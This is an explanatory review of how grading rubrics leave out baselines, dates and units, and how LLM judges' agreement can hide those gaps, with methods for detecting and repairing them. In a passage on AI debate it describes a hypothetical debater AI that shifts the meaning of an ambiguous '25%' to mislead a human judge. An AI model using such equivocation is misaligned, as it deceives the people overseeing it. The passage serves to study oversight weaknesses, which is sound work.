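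A complete rule can also give the wrong result if the scores come from the wrong person. In MultiPref, four people rated each pair of replies on three criteria and overall. The strict rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of the other three. LLM judges have the same problem. On pairs where all four people had reported a conflict, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations despite the explicit rule, because its scores differed from theirs and showed no conflict.

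### Judges that share a default

Disagreement between LLM judges reveals a gap in the rubric only if they fill it differently. Suppose 95% of LLM judges take the relative reading of the risk criterion, whereas 60% of human graders did in the earlier example. Two LLM judges then disagree on only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the items with the gap, compared with 48% for two people. On the same 100 items, 30 of them with the gap, kappa rises from 0.71 to about 0.94, even though the rubric is just as incomplete.

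In the Thai bar-exam study, the three examiners had an alpha of −0.34, which is worse than chance, on the question where the grading regulation doesn't say how to treat a missing citation. Three LLM judges with the same materials had an alpha of 0.68. All three LLM judges mentioned the missing section every time they graded one of the disputed answers, and they treated the omission in roughly the same way.

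Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the panel to 26 LLM judges. On the disputed answers, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three scored between the lenient and strict examiners, and one came close to the strict examiner, but not consistently. An evaluator with only the LLM scores would have had little reason to suspect that the regulation lacked a rule. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the human panel makes the gap even harder to notice, because a judge that took the strict view would match the panel's average less well and so be passed over. The evidence comes from three answers and one strict examiner, so it shows that a shared default can hide a gap but not how often this happens.

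*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses a case in which judge models often disagreed about how to apply the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Earlier researchers had treated the disagreement as a fault and proposed refining the rules to remove it. The paper argues that agreement might have been more troubling, since it would suggest that only one reading was possible. Refining the rule is surely the right response to a missing unit or baseline, but the warning still applies because judges can come to agree without anyone supplying the missing value. Han and Kim found that rewriting the clauses judges disagreed on most made the judges agree more with each other but not with people.

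Other studies find that judges make the same mistakes, but don't establish why. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on far fewer than one item. A shared reading could produce this pattern, but so could difficult items or wrong labels.

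Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) come closer to the question of unstated values in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared judges with human raters on seven sets of texts graded on ordered scales, and the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven. The gap in severity was largest on essays by English learners, where people put 36% of the grades in the top two levels and none of five judge set-ups put more than 4.2% there.

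The human raters had worked from the original instructions, while the judges used the researchers' own version of the rubric, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. For example, the raters might have compared each essay with other learners' work, while the judges compared it with a native speaker's. Rao and Callison-Burch list unstated conventions as one possible cause, along with the judges' shared training, overly literal reading and reluctance to give top marks. They say their data can't separate these causes. Another judge, Perplexity's Decider, had the same criteria and matched the human grades on these essays about as often as the human raters matched each other, so whatever the criteria left out didn't mislead every judge.

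How closely LLM judges agree with people also depends on the type of rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same items. On a rubric whose criteria graders could verify, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

### Agreement that comes from the rubric

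Judges may also agree because they are using the same rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) grade the responses of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores on individual responses had a correlation of only 0.72. The rankings agree more closely because averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of the disagreement, and because the models ranged from ones with no instruction training to strong reasoning models, which makes them easy to rank. A developer who uses the scores as rewards for single responses gets the less reliable signal.

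A smaller experiment, using responses from only two of the models, tested where the agreement came from. When each judge wrote its own rubric for every task, the average correlation between judges was 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them. Song and colleagues report that sharing a rubric's structure restored 62% of total agreement, apparently meaning that the increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the new correlation. Sharing a complete rubric made little further difference.

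The paper concludes that much of the agreement reported between LLM judges is an artefact of the shared rubric. But a rubric is supposed to make graders assess the same things. If one judge grades a horror story mainly on atmosphere and another mainly on grammar, their scores should differ, and shared headings should bring them closer. The experiment shows that agreement depends heavily on what the judges are told to look at, but without human grades it can't show whether the shared headings made the scores better or worse. All the tasks were also writing tasks, which give graders more freedom than a number or a date does.

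One of their examples involves an unstated reference point. A task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company after 2021, and the response projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring. Claude and Gemini both scored it above 9 out of 10, and their agreement hid a problem, because China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Whether the plan was viable depended on the law at that date, which the rubric apparently didn't tell the judges to check. When the researchers made the judges write down relevant knowledge before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

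In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts from the text of the grading criteria. The criteria came from HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions, and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier predicted the verdicts better than chance, even though it never saw the conversations or the responses.

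This alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, as the physicians' grades on HealthBench showed, so a classifier can learn which ones usually pass even if the judge reads every response carefully.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested the judge directly by giving it pairs of responses to the same conversation, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion, it did so in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Some of these failures may come from the test material, because another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the paired responses and the reversed criteria. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also old and weak by now. Still, two copies of a judge like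 this would agree on many items for reasons that have little to do with the response, so a rubric writer could learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether a criterion lacks a baseline, a date or a unit.

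## Finding the reference points that a rubric leaves out

The most direct way to find out whether a criterion lacks a value is to fill the gap in each plausible way and see whether the grade changes:

1. List the plausible readings. For every comparison in the criterion, ask "compared with what?" For every fact that can change, ask "on what date?" For every number, ask "in what unit?"
2. Write one version of the criterion for each reading and change nothing else.
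3. Have graders apply each version, and the original, to the same work.
4. Compare the grades.

The criterion "reports a risk reduction above 20%" would have two versions, one requiring a relative reduction above 20% and the other an absolute reduction above 20 percentage points. An answer that reports a fall in risk from 4% to 3% passes only the relative version, so its grade depends on the missing reference point. An answer that reports a fall from 50% to 10% passes both, so testing only answers like this one would not reveal the omission.

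Grades can also change for other reasons. People remember answers they have already graded, and an LLM judge may change its verdict after any rewording. It's therefore best to give each person only one version, and to include a version that rewords the criterion without adding a value. If that version changes the grades as much as the others do, the missing value probably isn't the cause. (The date controls for internet standards and Xin's rewritten gold answers work similarly, since they vary one thing and check the verdict.)

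### How much of the variance comes from the reading

Graders who share a reading can still disagree, and a standard formula separates the two sources of variance:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | R)] + Var(E[G | R])

G is the grade one answer receives (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and R is the grader's reading of the rubric. E[Var(G | R)] is the average variance in grades among graders who share a reading. Var(E[G | R]) is the variance of the pass rate across readings.

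Suppose 60% of graders take the relative reading and pass the answer 90% of the time, while the other 40% take the absolute reading and pass it 10% of the time.

- The overall pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the total variance is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436.
- Within each reading, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- Between the readings, it is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.58)² = 0.1536.

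Differences in how graders read the criterion account for 0.1536 of the 0.2436 variance in grades, or 63%. The probability that two random graders disagree is twice the variance, or about 49%. If the criterion specified the reading, they would disagree 18% of the time.

In an experiment, researchers decide how many graders get each version, so they have to estimate the 60% from the grades given under the original wording. If 58% of those graders pass the answer, then 0.58 = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so q, the share of graders who choose the relative reading, is 0.6. With 50 graders, the standard error of this estimate is about 9 percentage points, even if the other two pass rates are exact. The calculation also assumes that there are only two readings, and that graders who choose a reading themselves apply it the same way as graders whose criterion states it. A pass rate of 99% under the original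 wording would suggest a third reading, because no mixture of 90% and 10% can produce it.

The split should be calculated separately for each answer. Suppose half the answers to a question about the most populous country say "India" and half say "China". Graders who have 2025 in mind pass the "India" answers, and graders who have 2018 in mind pass the "China" answers. Both groups pass 50% of all the answers, so the pooled data would show no effect of the assumed year, even though the groups disagree about every answer.

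If every grader takes the relative reading, differences in reading explain none of the variance in grades. Regrading can still reveal the gap in the criterion, because the grade changes when the criterion specifies the absolute reading, but someone must first list that reading as a possibility.

### Asking a model to list the readings

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) automates a similar test for questions. One LLM writes several clarifications of a question, such as "this country refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?" A second LLM answers the question several times with each clarification. The method measures how much the answers depend on the clarification.

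It uses entropy instead of variance, because entropy also works for answers that aren't numbers, such as names:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

H(Y) is the entropy of all the answers together, and E[H(Y | C)] is the average entropy of the answers to one clarified question. The difference, I(Y; C), is the part due to the clarification. In the grading example, the total is 0.98 bits, of which 0.51 come from the reading and an average of 0.47 remain within a reading. The reading accounts for 52% of the entropy but 63% of the variance, so the two percentages aren't interchangeable.

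Hou and colleagues used two datasets to test whether this measure could distinguish ambiguous inputs from clear ones. AmbigQA consists of real questions, including one about the lowest number on the FM dial, where the answer depends on the country. AmbigInst has instructions that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Clarifications used | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
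|---|---|---|
| None (entropy of the answers alone) | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last two rows use the same formula, so the better results in the last row come from a better list of readings. AmbigQA reports that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so a model that writes clarifications from the question alone will miss some of them. The models in this test are old, and newer ones would probably list more readings.

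The method also raises false alarms. Clear questions in AmbigQA scored 0.28 on average, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. The researchers sampled only ten answers at a time, so some chance variation looks like an effect of the clarification.

Hou and colleagues' method can clarify the instruction or the question separately, which would be especially useful for grading. An evaluator could clarify only the criterion, then only the conversation that the graded reply came from, to see which one is missing information. That would help with HealthBench, where a detail such as the patient's age may be missing from both. However, Hou and colleagues designed the method for answering questions, and its accuracy on grading criteria is unknown.

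A simpler approach is to show a model the rubric and ask what is wrong with it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested this with 60 expert-written rubrics. They made eight copies of each rubric, put a different kind of flaw in each copy, and showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 copies and the 60 originals. The model had to name the flaw or answer "none", and it was right 56.7% of the time.

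The model did worst on a flaw called "ungrounded verification", which it identified in none of 60 rubrics. The researchers class this flaw as a kind of ambiguity, alongside subjective language, and it is probably the closest of the eight flaws to a missing reference point. The model also recognised only 18% of the originals as sound, though some of them may have had real flaws. A statistical classifier named the planted flaw 75% of the time, but it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, and a rubric writer looking for gaps has no complete version to compare with.

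### Letting graders give more than one rating

A forced-choice form accepts exactly one rating, so a grader who notices a gap in the rubric can't report it. With response-set elicitation, graders mark every rating they consider reasonable.

Suppose 40% of graders think that only "pass" is reasonable for the 4%-to-3% answer, 20% think that only "fail" is, and 40% accept both. Their forced choices depend on what the last group does:

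| Graders who accept both ratings choose | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" every time | 80% | 20% |
| At random | 60% | 40% |
| "Fail" every time | 40% | 60% |

With response sets, where graders mark every rating they accept, 80% mark "pass" and 60% mark "fail". Everyone marks at least one rating, so the total exceeds 100% by the 40% of graders who accept both. If graders had to choose one rating, the same beliefs could produce a pass rate anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how those 40% chose.

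This also affects the choice of an LLM judge. Suppose the human graders choose "fail" whenever they accept both ratings as reasonable, so they pass the answer 40% of the time. Over repeated runs, judge A accepts the same ratings as the humans but chooses "pass" when it accepts both, so its pass rate is 80%. Judge B accepts only "pass" in 40% of runs and only "fail" in the other 60%, so its pass rate matches the humans'. An evaluator who sees only forced choices would select B, even though A agrees with the humans about which ratings are reasonable.

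Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined this problem with nine commercial LLMs on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the gap was usually smaller.

A response set doesn't show why a grader accepts both ratings. The cause could be a missing baseline, a vague word or a borderline answer, so it helps to ask for a reason. A grader who thinks only of the relative reading will mark only "pass", and if all the graders do this, the criterion will look complete.

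### Rules that models apply differently

Disagreement between models can show rule writers where to look, without anyone listing the readings in advance. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used it to look for problems in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. The study had four steps:

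1. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence". LLMs wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one. This produced over 410,000 scenarios.
2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them.
3. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated step placed each response on the scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation across models, for whichever value divides them more. A score of 1.5 counts as high. Six models at 1 and six at 4 would produce exactly that score.
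4. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. A response counted as flagged if most of the three evaluators called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues pay most attention to scenarios where all five responses were flagged. If models try very different responses and none is acceptable, the rules may contradict each other. These are the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind:

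| Scenarios | At least one response flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In another sample, all five responses were flagged in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

High disagreement clearly predicts that some response will be flagged, but it is weaker evidence of a contradiction in the rules. Among scenarios with at least one flagged response, all five responses were flagged only slightly more often in those that divided the OpenAI models (6.2%, or 5.1 / 82.1) than in the random ones (4.6%, or 1.1 / 23.9). But more varied responses should make it more likely that at least one complies, so we might have expected the share to fall.

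The evaluators often disagreed with each other as well. Across 5,000 responses, Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses and o3 flagged 35.5%, and at those rates they would agree on about 51% by chance.

The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers combine the evaluators' verdicts. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, the share in which all five responses are flagged rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if a flag from any one evaluator is enough.

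Zhang and colleagues looked at the evaluators' reasoning and attributed most of the disagreements to interpretation rather than oversight. In one case, a user asked how a bank's algorithm assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude rated this compliant, but o3 classified it as financial advice and flagged the missing disclaimer. A rule writer who saw both explanations would know to specify whether the disclaimer rule covers educational examples.

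Looking for disagreement can also flag rules that need no repair. When a user asked how to make tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build firearms, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The evaluators considered all the responses compliant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification isn't detailed enough to separate better responses from worse ones, but its writers may have been content to leave open whether a model should suggest alternatives.

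The test misses problems that all the models handle the same way, just as a panel of LLM judges misses a gap when every judge assumes the same default. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement was low. But the evaluators flagged every refusal, because under the specification models should also present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Most of the problems in the study were vague terms or conflicts between principles, so it offers only indirect evidence about baselines, dates and units.

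### Which disputes discussion can settle

People who disagree about a grade can explain their reasoning to each other. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when doing so resolves the disagreement. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. This second task came with a definition of the relation.

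Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter each and gave them two rounds of written discussion. Afterwards each worker privately chose a label again, or marked the case as irresolvable, and said what had caused the disagreement. A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. After some workers dropped out, 308 groups remained, a third of them with just two people.

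Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if their members blamed it on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Suppose a group in which nobody names any of these causes has a 50% chance of resolving its dispute. In the fitted model, that chance falls to about 19% if everyone blames the definition or everyone blames contradictory evidence, and to about 10% if everyone blames taste.

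But the workers named these causes after the discussion. Some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree, so the result doesn't prove that fuzzy definitions make disputes harder to resolve.

Workers' comments suggest that a written definition helps. Some said they settled a dispute by going back to the definition of "living in" a place, while others complained that they had no instructions on what makes a review sarcastic. But the two tasks didn't differ significantly in how often groups resolved their disputes.

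For the study's sentences about people and places, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% blamed it after the discussion. Perhaps the discussion reminded them of the instruction not to guess at missing information. The model did not select missing context as a predictor of whether a group would agree.

Discussion is a good way for graders to discover different readings of a rubric. Some workers reported changing their answers after others pointed out an assumption they had made. Two graders who compare their calculations for the 4%-to-3% answer would quickly see that one used the starting risk and the other didn't. But they can't tell from the answer which quantity the rubric writer meant, so they should take the dispute back to the writer.

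If graders settle on a reading themselves, their agreement may hide the gap in the rubric again. One group may choose the relative reading and another the absolute one, and each will then submit unanimous grades. A record of each group's discussion would at least show which reading it chose, but a group whose members all start with the same reading will have no discussion to record.

### Banning the disputed word

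Graders don't always realise that they are using a word in different senses. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for this. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. In one of his examples, which leaves the baseline unstated, one person says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player, though they may agree on his exact height.

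The test, which Chalmers calls the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a claim, stated without that word, that the parties still disagree about and that forms part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there isn't, the dispute is probably verbal.

Suppose two graders disagree about the 4%-to-3% answer and may no longer use the term "risk reduction". Both accept that the answer reports 4 cases in 100 without treatment and 3 in 100 with it, which is a quarter fewer cases, or one fewer per 100 patients. They have nothing left to disagree about, so their disagreement is spurious. If one of them had misread the second figure as 3.8%, they would still disagree about that number without using the term, and could check it against the answer.

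In a variant of the test, the graders replace the banned word with two new ones, one for each meaning. They could use "reduction-1" for the relative figure and "reduction-2" for the absolute one, then grade the answer on both, which is a small-scale version of the regrading test.

Graders may object that they weren't using private meanings, because both were trying to follow the rubric writer's. According to Chalmers, if two people both defer to the accepted meaning of a word, one of them may be wrong about it, but their dispute is still verbal. Likewise, one grader may be right about what the writer intended and the other wrong, even though they agree about the work.

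A verbal dispute can still matter, as in Chalmers's example of the law, where the meaning of "murder" has serious consequences. A candidate's grade may likewise depend on which meaning of "risk reduction" applies, so discovering that the dispute is verbal doesn't settle the grade.

The test can mislead when the banned word has no substitute. If a language's only moral term is "good", banning that word leaves people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and involve especially basic concepts. Criteria about values come closest to this problem. Two graders who disagree about whether a benefit "justifies" the side effects may struggle to restate their dispute without that word, but that doesn't mean the dispute is verbal.

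Graders can also agree on a grade while reading the rubric differently. Two graders may both pass an answer in which risk falls from 50% to 10%, one taking "risk reduction" to mean relative reduction and the other absolute. Asking each of them to justify the pass without the words "risk reduction" would expose the difference before they grade an answer that passes on only one of the readings.

The same precaution could help a person judge a debate between two AI systems, which argue for opposing answers to a question that the person can't easily check alone. A debater could exploit an ambiguous claim by changing its meaning during the debate. Suppose one debater says that a treatment "cuts the risk by 25%". When its opponent objects that only one patient in 100 benefits, the first debater replies that it meant the relative reduction, which is indeed 25%. It then argues that the treatment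 is worth its cost because it spares 25 patients in every 100. Each statement may sound reasonable to the judge, but no single reading of the 25% supports the whole argument.

If the judge bans percentages and asks for the number of patients in 100 with and without treatment, the debater has to say 3 and 4, and its argument about cost fails. But the judge will ask only if somebody has pointed out the ambiguity. If both debaters and the judge take "25%" to mean 25 patients in 100, as many of the dentists in Rio de Janeiro did, nobody will dispute the figure, and the judge will have no reason to ban percentages.

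## Repairing a rubric and checking the repair

Once someone has found a missing reference point, the rubric writer can add it. Suppose a software team's rubric has the criterion "shows a recent 20% improvement in speed", and the grader has these results for the team's file converter:

| Version | Released | Files per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2026 | 100 |
| 2 | May 2026 | 125 |
| 3 | August 2026 | 119 |
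| 4 | October 2026 | 112 |

A repaired criterion could read: "On 1 September 2026, the current version converted at least 20% more files per minute than version 1, with up to 1 percentage point allowed for measurement error." The converter passes, because version 3 was current on that date and was 19% faster than version 1. Changing any one of the four added values reverses the verdict:

| Value added | Alternative | Result with the alternative |
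|---|---|---|
| Compared with version 1 | Version 2 | 5% slower, fail |
| As of 1 September | 1 November | 12% faster, fail |
| In files per minute | Seconds per file | 16% less time, fail |
| Tolerance of 1 point | No tolerance | 19% is below 20%, fail |

With two options for each value, there are 16 possible criteria, and the converter passes only this one.

The baseline and date specify which two versions to compare, and the unit specifies which percentage to calculate. The tolerance determines how to grade near misses, but it only moves the boundary, so a gain of 18.9% now narrowly fails. The word "recent" should be removed. Otherwise, a grader could still fail the converter because January is too long ago.

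Graders still have to judge whether the test files resemble the ones people really convert, and whether to trust the measurements. They also have to weigh the extra speed against any loss of quality if the rubric includes that tradeoff.

The old wording doesn't show whether the team meant version 1 or version 2, so someone with authority over the rubric has to choose. Regrading won't reveal a wrong choice, because graders who had disagreed about the baseline will agree once the criterion specifies one, even the wrong one.

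### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether LLM judges' disagreements can guide repairs without any help from human ratings. They used three datasets that people had already rated: SummEval (400 news summaries, rated on four qualities), HealthBench (1,000 of its physician-graded items) and USR (360 chatbot replies, rated on six qualities). The experiment had six steps:

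1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into clauses. With HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, this made 75 clauses.
2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) applied every clause to about a fifth of the items.
3. The researchers calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. If three judges pass an item and two fail it, 6 of the 10 pairs disagree. For each quality, they selected the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five and never more than half.
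4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the items that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
5. As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest, in the same way.
6. The judges scored the remaining items with each version of the rubric.

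The editor rewrote 23 clauses in each condition. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and tests before the judges scored anything, but in their own version-control system rather than an outside registry. They counted a rise in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
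|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

(Agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, a score based on F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rank correlation for USR, so the last column isn't comparable between rows.)

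On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with the experts. Presenting the rubric as a list of clauses lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556 before any rewriting. Rewriting the disputed clauses then raised alpha by 0.090 from 0.556, while rewriting randomly chosen clauses raised it by only 0.016, so selecting clauses by disagreement clearly mattered. But SummEval had only six disputed clauses, so the result depends on a few edits.

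Neither HealthBench nor USR showed a rise in alpha that counted as an effect. On USR, alpha rose by only 0.027 over the original rubric, although the interval for the rise excluded zero. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians appeared to fall, but the drop was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the table.

HealthBench was also a weak test because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 120 of the 799 items scored (15%). Even if alpha on those items had risen as much as it did on SummEval, overall alpha would have risen by only about 0.01, less than the experiment could reliably detect.

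Selecting criteria by disagreement can also miss faulty ones. One HealthBench criterion requires the judge to fail any response that asks the user for more context, and to record "true" if the response doesn't. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule, then recorded "true". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response. This criterion was not among the five with the most disagreement, so it was left unchanged.

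### Did the editor choose the wrong reading?

Han and Kim suggest that a rewritten clause may commit the judges to a reading that the human raters didn't use. Suppose three judges take "a risk reduction above 20%" as relative and two take it as absolute. If the editor adds "absolute", all five will agree with each other. But if the human raters used the relative reading, the three judges who shared it no longer will.

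The data are not enough to test this explanation, because nobody recorded how the human raters read the clauses, and the editor wrote only one new version of each. A test would need a version of each clause for every plausible reading, to see which one brings the judges closest to the human ratings. If the editor's version often did worse than another, the explanation would gain support.

One comparison weakly supports it. Agreement with people was lower after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the random ones, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. However, all three confidence intervals include zero, and 16 of the random clauses came with examples, compared with 12 of the disputed ones.

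The SummEval result could also have occurred without any wrong choices. Han and Kim compared the average of the five judges' scores with the average of three experts' scores. Suppose a summary deserves 5 on one reading and 3 on another, and both judges and experts are split between the two. The judges' average is already close to the experts'. A clause that makes every judge give a 5 raises alpha but moves the judges' average away from the experts'. Alternatively, the editor may have chosen the right reading for some clauses and the wrong one for others, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

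The examples may not have helped much either. The editor could use only answers on which all five judges had agreed. Such answers, like the fall in risk from 50% to 10%, often get the same verdict on every reading of the rubric, so they can't show a judge which reading to use. A fall from 4% to 3% could show this, but only if someone who knows the intended reading supplies the verdict.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

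### Examples, separate questions and longer rubrics

Examples graded by people can convey a standard that the rubric leaves out. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave edited rubrics to two LLM judges and compared their scores with human scores based on the original rubrics. The edited essay rubrics added context and three example essays that people had scored high, medium and low, and the judges scored each quality in a separate call.

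On one essay task, GPT-4o's scores for word choice had a correlation with human scores of 0.439 when it scored all the qualities in one call, 0.452 when it scored each in a separate call, and 0.554 when the separate calls also included the context and examples. Most of the gain came from the context and examples. But adding them lowered Llama 3.1 70B's correlation from 0.547 to 0.507.

Huynh and colleagues also report that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement. GPT-4o's overall essay scores correlated with human scores at 0.437 on the task with the most complex rubric, and at 0.695 and 0.629 on two tasks with simpler rubrics. The tasks differed in other ways too, so complexity may not be the cause.

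*Autorubric* reports a smaller gain from examples. Giving a judge five graded examples raised its accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, 54 improved and 32 got worse.

Splitting a rubric into smaller parts is riskier. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of presenting a rubric to LLM judges. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

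| Method | Student essays | Responses to harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric in one call | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Sub-criteria written by a model | 13.6% | 23.5% | not tested | not tested |
| One call for each required item | not tested | not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Whole rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |

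All five judges in the study did worse with model-written sub-criteria than with the single rubric, on both datasets where the researchers tried them. The loss may partly come from the weights, which the researchers tuned on synthetic answers. But checking one item at a time helped the smaller judges on the biology questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. These judges are all old, and newer ones may handle long rubrics better.

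ResearchRubrics, the 2025 benchmark of research questions, found a similar contrast. According to Han and Kim, its agreement with people rose when criteria included concrete examples and fell when an LLM elaborated the criteria. In Han and Kim's own experiment, a simple rewrite of the whole rubric changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset, perhaps because they had told the editor not to add new concepts. Elaboration may therefore lower agreement by adding requirements that the human graders never applied, rather than by changing the wording.

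None of these studies tested adding a missing baseline, date or unit. Those additions make a criterion longer, but splitting the speed criterion into four would be a mistake, because separate items such as "states the baseline" and "states the date" would test whether the team documented its results properly, and the converter could pass all of them without getting any faster.

### Dropping criteria or consulting human preferences

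Another way to raise agreement is to drop the criteria that cause disagreement. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the LLM judges agree on it:

score = (1 + items with unanimous verdicts) / (2 + all items)

The strictest setting keeps a criterion if its score is at least 0.8. The score is the number of items with unanimous verdicts plus 1, divided by the total number of items plus 2. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 9 of 10 items scores 10/12, or 0.83, and is kept, while one with 8 of 10 scores 0.75 and is dropped. The added constants pull scores from small samples toward 0.5, so a criterion tested on only two items also scores 0.75 and is dropped, even if the verdicts on both are unanimous.

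On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. But the two figures cover different sets of criteria, so kappa could rise without any verdict becoming more accurate. On financial decision tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria.

Dropping the speed criterion would end the dispute about it, but the team would no longer be grading speed. The filter would also keep a criterion with a missing value if all the judges assumed the same value. On JudgmentBench criteria, the judges' agreement with each other was only weakly correlated with their agreement with people (0.127), and the judges passed 56% to 63% of the answers while people passed 47%. The method also needs at least three judges to provide a useful signal.

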